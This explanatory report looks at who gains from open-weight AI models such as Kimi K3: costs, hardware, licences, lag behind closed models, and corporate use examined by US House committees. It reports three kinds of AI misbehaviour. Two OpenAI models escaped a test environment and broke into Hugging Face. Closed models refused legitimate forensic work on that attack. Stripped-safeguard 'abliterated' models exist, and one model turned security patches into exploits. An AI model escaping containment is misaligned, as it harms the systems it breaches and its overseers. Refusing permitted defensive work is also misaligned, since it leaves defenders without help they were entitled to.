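# Who benefits when AI models are shared openly across borders: governments or companies

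## What open-weight models are and how they are shared

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them. A computer answers a user's question by combining it with the weights step by step, so anyone who has a copy of the weights has the working model. Developers publish the weights for free, and users in other countries can download them the same day. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Observers disagree about whether the biggest beneficiaries are private companies, militaries and security services, civilian governments with no leading AI developer at home, or the suppliers of the models and the chips that run them.

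A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes different levels of access that owners allow: an app only, a programming interface through which other software sends requests, or a service for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. At every level, the customer never holds the weights and depends on the owner's prices, rules and willingness to keep the service running.

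A downloadable model is not necessarily open source, although many people call it that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. A developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers do this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is an exception. The university published six models, the largest a download of 758 gigabytes, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions, and the code and logs. Anyone who has an open-weight model can run it, alter it and pass it on, but the Abu Dhabi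 release also lets people check what went into the models and repeat the training, if they have the money for the computing.

### From release to use: Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the usual steps. It launched the model on 16 July 2026 through its own service only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, still listed the open release as due by 27 July. On that day Moonshot uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a model hub, or website where developers publish models for others to download. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

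Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to its model card, but uses only 104 billion of them to produce any one word. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks, known as experts, and a routing step selects 16 of them for each piece of text. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next word may need different experts, so a user has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights available.

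The licence that Moonshot AI releases with K3's files lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model, with two conditions for large commercial users. A firm that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry or bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff without owing Moonshot anything. The newsletter Interconnected points out that nearly every platform that resells models already exceeds that $20 million annual threshold, so a cloud company almost certainly has to negotiate with Moonshot before selling access to K3.

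K3's licence also fails the Open Source Initiative's test for open source, because it makes some users ask permission. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source, but Willison observes that Moonshot itself only uses the term "open weight".

Few users have 1.6 terabytes of fast memory, so third parties shrink the model through quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits. Unsloth, a firm that prepares models for local use, offers copies as small as 594 gigabytes, or about 1.7 bits per weight on average, in its guide *Kimi K3*. It measured the loss in quality by comparing each copy's top-ranked word with the full model's. The two matched 79 per cent of the time for the smallest copy and 90 per cent for an 861-gigabyte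 copy. A copy from volunteers outside Unsloth, slightly larger than Unsloth's smallest, had 21 times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Unsloth was judging its own work, but two downloads named Kimi K3 can evidently differ a good deal in quality. Even the smallest copy needs 610 gigabytes of memory, which requires a server or a very expensive workstation.

A quantised copy is one kind of derivative model, a model made by adapting another. Fine-tuning produces others. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave the example of users who train a model on text from a language or culture that its maker left out. It noted that such work takes much less skill, money and computing than training from scratch. K3 is too large for most volunteers to fine-tune, so they work mainly on smaller models. Other alterations remove safeguards. CBS News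 found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a label for versions that no longer refuse requests. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require access to weights, so it works on closed models too. Google distilled its small open Gemma models from its closed Gemini, according to the analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

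The remaining step is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. An organisation can do this on its own machines, and Hugging Face's catalogue for Dell customers lists K3 for a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips. It can also pay a hosting company to run the model. Willison found that on release day seven providers already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, and that most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $15 per million written. Who runs the model determines who sees the data. A firm that uses Moonshot's service sends its documents to Moonshot, just as it would send them to the developer of a closed model. A firm that uses a hosting company has to trust the host. An organisation that uses its own servers doesn't have to show its documents to anyone, and can run the model on an air-gapped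 network, which has no connection to the internet.

### Why nobody can recall a release, and why its maker sees little of it

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI gave up the option of withdrawing a model in this way when it published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b that August, because existing copies would keep working even if it deleted the files from Hugging Face.

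People also share copies outside the hubs. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model in 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single site can stop the distribution. Removal from a hub is still a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NTIA added that legal takedown requests are more effective against large models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. By that reasoning, a court could stop most hosts in its jurisdiction from selling K3, but it would have much more trouble with a copy on a foreign ministry's own servers.

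Open weights attract users partly because providers cannot change or withdraw them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this dependable base among the benefits of open weights. States that want AI sovereignty, the ability to run and govern AI without permission from a foreign company or government, especially value it.

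Makers of open-weight models have less control over how their models are used, and they also see less of that use. CBS News reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. Moonshot can't see how K3 is used on other people's machines. It knows the traffic on its own service, the hub's download count and whatever people who adapt the model choose to publish, and it will presumably learn something about volumes on other hosts from its agreements with them. The maker can't see an organization's internal use, which is what a military or an intelligence service would choose. Evidence about users therefore comes largely from indirect signs such as download statistics.

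### From BERT to Kimi K3

Open release is older than the commercial AI industry. RedMonk traces it to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. It became routine for language models after Google published BERT, a model for analysing text, in late 2018. During 2019 researchers adapted BERT to other languages and subjects and shared the results through software and a website from Hugging Face, then a small start-up. OpenAI departed from this practice the same year by withholding its text generator GPT-2, partly for fear of spam. It published the weights nine months later but kept the next version, GPT-3, closed.

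In August 2022, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion together with academic researchers in Munich and the company Runway. It ran on a single gaming graphics card and attracted hobbyists. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly online. That July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

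Chinese developers then took the lead. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Later that month, Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since GPT-2. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, some welcomed them as a gain for transparency, while others feared malicious use. RedMonk notes that by 2026, with rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models were Chinese.

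Kimi K3 came close to that summer's closed frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time). Moonshot AI reported that it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed Fable by about ten points without tools on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, and RedMonk places it tenth on an index of more practical tasks.

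A developer's openness can vary from one release to the next. Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in 2026 and has since promised to open it. Moonshot requires hosts of K3 to make a deal, whereas it asked large commercial users of the earlier K2 only to display the name. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are open in some way.

### Governments, companies and four measures of benefit

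"Government" covers ministries, militaries, intelligence services and other public agencies, and publicly funded model projects. It includes AISI, which uses models as well as testing them, since its Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights. Abu Dhabi's government founded the university behind K2-Horizon, so that university also counts. "Company" covers private firms that make, adapt or host models, sell the chips, or use the results.

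Some uses of open-weight models benefit both governments and companies. When a defence contractor builds one into a system for an army, the contractor earns a fee and the army gains a capability, so the benefit shouldn't be credited to either alone. State-backed firms are harder to classify. According to RedMonk, China uses an $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund and similar vehicles to help subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, though RedMonk gives no amount for any single firm. These firms are companies, since they sell to customers and compete with one another, but diplomatic gains from their releases go to the Chinese state.

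Benefit can mean four things. The first is how much an organisation uses the models, measured by the number of requests it sends or the share of its work they do. The second is money saved or earned. The American telecom company AT&T now runs about a quarter of its AI use on open models, some of them Chinese, and reports lower costs, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. The third is the ability to do something the user otherwise couldn't, such as analyse secret files that no outside service may see. The fourth is influence over others, such as a say in technical standards or a stronger position in diplomacy. In the month K3 launched, Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-led organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Capable free models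 make such an offer more attractive.

The measures can favour different parties in a single episode. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the investigation. Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. It then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, quantised by Nvidia, to work out how the intrusion had happened.

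The episode accounts for very little use. Z.ai presumably collected no fee for a copy that ran within Hugging Face's own infrastructure, whereas Nvidia sells the chips that such copies run on. Hugging Face gained the new ability. An intelligence service with the same problem would have gained as much, but would probably not have published an account of it. Z.ai and China gained influence because American opponents of restrictions on Chinese models, including Brookings, now cite the case.

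## How a public release changes who can build and use advanced AI

An organisation that wants its own advanced AI has to pay to train a model, adapt it to the task, and run it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others no longer have to pay for the training, but they still have to pay to adapt and run the model. Both costs depend heavily on the model's size. A student can run a small open-weight model on a laptop, but running Kimi K3 would strain the computing budget of many ministries.

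### Training, adapting and running

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and cites a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4. Developers have since become reluctant to publish such details. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI instead gives rough estimates of how many arithmetic operations were used to train each model. It lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many.

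Rental prices give a rough estimate of training costs in dollars. In July 2026 the cloud firm Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $2 each. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, training K2.5 would have taken about 4 million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. GPT-5 would have cost about $90 million. Neither sum includes staff, data or failed experiments, and a newcomer would also need thousands of chips at the same time.

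Adapting a released model costs far less than training one from scratch, because the weights already work. The main obstacle is memory. A common method of fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its latest correction and several running totals. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 128 GB, which two large data-centre chips can hold, but Kimi K3 would take about 45 TB. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so a hobbyist can adapt a small model on one gaming card. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs by fine-tuning as minimal, which is fair for small models but not for the largest.

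The cost of running a model continues for as long as anyone uses it, and it grows with the number of users.

### How much hardware a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop has. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1.4 TB.

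K3's 1.56 TB of files exceed that, partly because Moonshot stores some of the weights at higher precision. The machine also needs working memory for the accumulated text in each user's session. The earlier Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, so the simple calculation gives 500 GB. However, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the developers of a widely used free program for running models, specifies about 640 GB. It is sensible to add a quarter or more to the simple calculation, and long documents or many simultaneous users can increase the amount needed.

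These margins determine which machines can run K3. According to figures from the cloud firm Spheron, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 GB of fast memory, which leaves about 743 GB for computation once the model's files are loaded. A server with eight of the slightly older B200s has 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little to hold the files, so its owner needs two servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting in a single B300 machine. AMD (2026) ran a copy on eight of its own MI355X chips. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, according to the hosting firm Northflank.

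At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, a cluster that runs one copy of K3 costs about $46,000 for a 30-day month, or $560,000 a year. On Moonshot's own service, $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens of K3's output, at $15 per million. To beat the service on price, the renter would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens a second around the clock, ignoring the smaller charge for tokens the model reads. When vLLM's developers tested K3 on 16 newer chips, a single user received 118 tokens a second, or 370 when a small model guessed several tokens ahead for K3 to check. An organisation that rents a cluster for a few dozen staff is therefore paying mostly for privacy and control.

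Free weights also do not guarantee cheap answers from a hosting company. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, spent an average of $0.94 per task on K3, compared with $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 on Claude Opus 4.8. AISI found larger savings when it compared pairs of models on security tasks that both could solve reliably. At advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Across these comparisons, the saving ranges from about 10 to 98 per cent.

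### Who can pay for what

The table below applies these costs to six kinds of actor. The entries are rough judgements, since budgets vary widely within each kind. "Middle power" here means a state with substantial resources, but far fewer than the United States or China.

| Actor | Train a frontier model | Adapt a released model | Run a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | No | Small models, on a gaming card | Small models on a laptop; the largest through a host, or very slowly at home |
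| Criminal group | No | Small and mid-sized models | As an individual, plus rented or stolen computing |
| Small firm | No | Mid-sized models, on rented chips | The largest, if it has enough customers to share the cost |
| Ministry | No | Most models, with skilled staff or a contractor | The largest, on its own servers, for a limited number of staff |
| Middle power | Usually only models below the frontier | All sizes | All sizes, limited by how many chips it can obtain |
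| Great power | Yes, mostly through its companies | All sizes | All sizes, in many copies at once |

A release makes the most difference to those in the middle of the table, such as a small firm or a ministry, which could never have trained a model like K3 but can run it. An individual could already use a closed model for a monthly fee, and a great power already has frontier developers. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the hosting company, which has no outside investors, had K3 working within a day of the release on two machines with eight B200s each. Umans had no partnership deal with Moonshot, but it already processed a trillion tokens a week, so it could spread the cost over an existing business.

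Individuals can run K3 on cheaper hardware than the memory figures suggest if they accept slow answers. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on K3's Hugging Face page, proposes using a second-hand server with ordinary memory instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, so the server has to read about 52 GB of weights per token. The proposed memory can deliver about 400 GB a second at best, which limits the server to about eight tokens a second. That might be fast enough for a patient hobbyist, but it would be too slow for an office.

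### The access effect and the performance effect

Even without releases, AI spreads as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money invested in computing to train it. Two trends raise the performance that a given investment buys. Better chips provide more computing per dollar, with price-performance doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms need less computing for the same result. In image recognition, the computing needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

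A rising *f* has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same money buys higher performance, which benefits everyone, including those who were already ahead. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor reaches a new ability first, the company later and the individual last. By then the large investor has abilities that neither of the others can afford.

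The largest AI budgets keep growing. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. There is equally clear evidence of the access effect, in which efficiency gains let more developers reach a given level of capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter of the computing that GPT-4 did, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

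An open release produces the access effect all at once, but no matching performance effect. Pilz and colleagues assume that actors have only the abilities of models they train themselves, but they list published weights as an exception because these let others skip the investment. On the day Moonshot published K3, the cost of obtaining a model of that quality fell for everyone from a frontier training budget to the cost of running it. A company that already has a better model gains little from a weaker one, apart from any ideas it can copy. The leaders stay ahead because they keep spending on the next model, and they can also run more copies of whatever they have.

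The value of a lead in AI depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful. For example, a filter that already catches most abusive messages gains little from further improvement. Many routine office tasks are probably like this, so a ministry using last year's model for them loses almost nothing. In zero-sum contests, such as financial trading or litigation, a small advantage can decide who wins. Cyber attack and defence are closer to these contests, so a free model that is good enough for a benefits office may not be enough for an intelligence service facing a better-equipped rival.

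### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, published in May 2026. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the four-month estimate is the average of the daily lags.

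The result depends on what "not significantly better" means. Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these samples. This test is generous, since a model can pass it even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

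Epoch also gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had, if anything, widened slightly. The May figure predates both Moonshot's K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

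Other testers mostly find somewhat longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI then judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks for the best open models of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable range for an organisation that can run the largest open models.

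People with ordinary computers wait longer for frontier-level AI than people with more powerful hardware. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Bostrom's argument: benefits now, a tighter race later

Pilz and colleagues' model describes who has which abilities, but not how openness changes the behaviour of those in the lead. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, addresses that question. It was written before modern language models existed, and uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings as they appear.

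Bostrom's short-term case for openness is economic. One person's use of software doesn't leave less for anyone else, so giving it away lets more people benefit at little extra cost. But a firm that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in new ones. Bostrom doesn't settle whether openness speeds up or slows down progress overall when law or custom forces it on everyone, but he thinks it plausibly speeds up progress when a single developer chooses it. He expects the near-term effects to be good on balance.

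The longer-term worry is that sharing algorithms leaves the leader in the race to build extremely advanced AI with less room for caution. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six months to make its finished system safe. With a long lead it can take the time, but in a close race a less careful developer would overtake it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system slower.

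Today's lag is close to the six months in this example. A closed developer that stopped for half a year might find that open-weight models had caught up with its own, though the followers could also slow down if they depend on copying the leader. Publishing weights also shares less than Bostrom had in mind, because a rival can use K3 without learning everything about how Moonshot trained it. But Moonshot did share some know-how along with the weights. It published part of the software that makes K3 fast, an independent programmer improved it for older H100 chips, and within a day vLLM's developers had tested the improvements on newer chips and built them into their own version.

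Bostrom also considers who gains power from openness. If algorithms are common property, influence depends more on computing power, which money can buy and governments can partly control. That favours the already rich and powerful, including states, over a single company with a secret breakthrough. But if the decisive step is one last idea added to shared knowledge, openness helps small groups. Bostrom concludes that openness could either strengthen or weaken established powers. K3's hardware needs fit the first possibility better, since even a free model of that size is most useful to those with many chips.

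### Criminal use

Public release also gives access to people whom no developer would accept as customers. In 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was based on the open-weight model GPT-J. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported the same year that offenders were making child sexual abuse images with image generators they had downloaded. Neither use needs a frontier model or expensive hardware, and users can often remove the safeguards on a downloaded model.

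More capable models can do more harm when misused. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that, in a researchers' test, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford that price. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

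AISI regards open models' lag behind closed ones as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use it to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag helps only defenders who can act quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in because it had engineers who could start using the model immediately.

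### What a download does not supply

Chips are the most obvious resource that a model download doesn't include, and they may become harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Nobody can take back the weights, but an organisation that doesn't own hardware depends on a cloud company, which can raise its prices or refuse service.

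The files also contain nothing about the user's own work. A tax office that wants answers based on its case records has to find those records, clean them and decide which staff may see which parts. If it fine-tunes the model on them, it also has to test the result. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

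Running K3 takes skilled staff, who are scarcer than the published instructions might suggest. vLLM's deployment recipe for the model is free, but following it requires knowing how to match drivers to chips, configure fast networks between machines and divide the model among processors. The recipe includes a warning that two settings can conflict on AMD hardware and corrupt the model's output without producing an error message. Umans could start running K3 within a day because it already ran other models on the same setup. Bostrom argued in 2017 that free software equalises people's chances only if they have the "requisite hardware and skill", and that it may favour the technically sophisticated.

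Integration means connecting the model to an organisation's existing databases, programs and procedures. K3 occasionally writes its commands to other programs in a format its own software doesn't expect, so the recipe advises checking each command and retrying any that fail. In long exchanges, Moonshot AI requires the connected software to send back the model's earlier reasoning in full, along with its answers. An experienced engineer can handle these details, but a ministry without one has to hire a company that can.

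## The case that companies are the main users

One reason to expect companies to be the main users of open-weight models is that they are more likely than ministries to employ engineers who can connect a model to existing systems. They also have more work for the models, such as answering a travel firm's customers day and night or writing a software firm's code all year. A manager can try a new model on such work without running a public tender, and if it does the job more cheaply, the firm keeps the savings. Government buyers often have less choice. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of US federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, while private firms remained free to use it.

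Open weights also give a firm some protection from its supplier. The head of an AI insurance business calls them an "exit right" in Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*. If the owner of a closed model raises its price, a customer has to pay or rebuild its product around a different model. The user of an open model can move the same weights to another host, which limits how much hosts can raise prices. This matters most to a firm whose supplier is also a competitor. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, is in that position because Anthropic sells both the models that such tools run on and its own coding tool, Claude Code.

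Even politicians who want American firms to stop relying on Chinese models accept much of this argument. In July 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models. They acknowledged that firms choose these models for practical reasons, including lower costs and not wanting to depend on a few closed providers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes the letter.

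### What three companies told Congress

The letter to DoorDash was part of an inquiry that began on 29 April 2026, when John Moolenaar, chair of the Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that the chairmen asked which Chinese models the firms used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers. Moolenaar worried that Chinese AI companies could hand over data from the two firms if Beijing asked for it, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

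The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. They drew on company documents, written answers, briefings and internal records of how the firms had evaluated models. The report covers only three companies, which the committees describe as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It is still valuable evidence because companies seldom disclose this much about their choice of models.

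Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, drew attention to the company in October 2025 by saying that it was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He also called the model "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

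Besides price, Airbnb cited flexibility, telling the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility" (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A firm that holds the weights can train the model on its own past cases and decide when to move to a new version. For a support service that handles the same kinds of complaint every day, this may matter more than a few extra points on a science benchmark.

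IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. So Alibaba received no fee for a model that Airbnb uses hundreds of thousands of times a day, though the company that runs the servers was presumably paid. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, which addresses much of Moolenaar's original concern.

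DoorDash reported the widest range of models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" ways, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family. The 25 families together may have cost as little as $125,000 to run, though the true figure could be far higher. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, so it does not seem to depend on any particular Chinese model for most of its uses.

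Anysphere went further than the other two and built its own product on a Chinese model. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model that it described as comparable to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the model.

Anysphere's gain is hard to price. The computing for K2.5's training would have cost about $8 million at 2026 rental prices, by the rough estimate above. That is little for a company that SpaceX bought in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion. Anysphere probably saved more on costs the estimate leaves out, such as failed experiments and specialists who can train a large model. It also saved time, which matters to a firm whose competitors release new models every few months.

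Anysphere told the committees that it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. By then it belonged to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, and Cursor had been helping to train them. It is hard to tell how much of the change of plan came from political pressure and how much from having a new parent company with its own models. A company can use an open model as a stopgap and drop it once it has something better, and Moonshot has no contractual hold on customers who only download its weights.

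The three companies used Chinese models partly because American open-weight ones were weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Uren names Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab among the American companies that have published open-weight models, but judges their models weaker than the Chinese ones. The committees want a national programme to close the gap, with public computing power and guaranteed demand from federal agencies. If the programme worked, companies could keep most of the benefits of open weights without using Chinese models.

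Companies have to weigh any saving against the risks. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that firms will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost. DoorDash, however, told the committees that it treats everything going into and out of the models as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This would matter more to a coding tool than to a service that summarises complaints about holiday flats. Uren finds the committees' account of the risks vague and notes that any AI system might have flaws that ordinary tests miss.

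### Control: the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026, when escaped OpenAI models entered the company's systems, shows a benefit of open weights that has little to do with price. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. The company acknowledged in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a record of more than 17,000 actions.

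Closed models refused much of this work because the logs contained real attack commands, working exploit code and traces of how the attacker controlled its tools. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, according to a statement quoted by The Stack.

Hugging Face gained two kinds of control. No outside company could decide which parts of the investigation the model was allowed to help with, and the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, stayed inside Hugging Face's own systems. The company did not yet know who was behind the attack. If it had sent the evidence to OpenAI's service, it would have shared it with the owner of the attacking models. Cost played a smaller part, although Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the closed models had also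 been slower and more expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted organisations access to their most capable models for security work. A member of one of these programmes might have avoided the refusals that Hugging Face received, but it would have needed approval before the attack and would still have had to send the evidence to an outside company.

Hugging Face is not a neutral source, since its business depends on people publishing and using open models. Jernite said that GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack very quickly, but the written disclosure credits the model only with the forensic analysis. Still, the central claim that closed models refused legitimate defensive work is plausible, because a safeguard that checks only the text of a request cannot reliably identify who sent it.

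Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own machines before an incident. A company that followed this advice might process few tokens with its open model for most of the year, but the model would still be valuable when the company's systems came under attack.

### Why many firms kept paying for closed models

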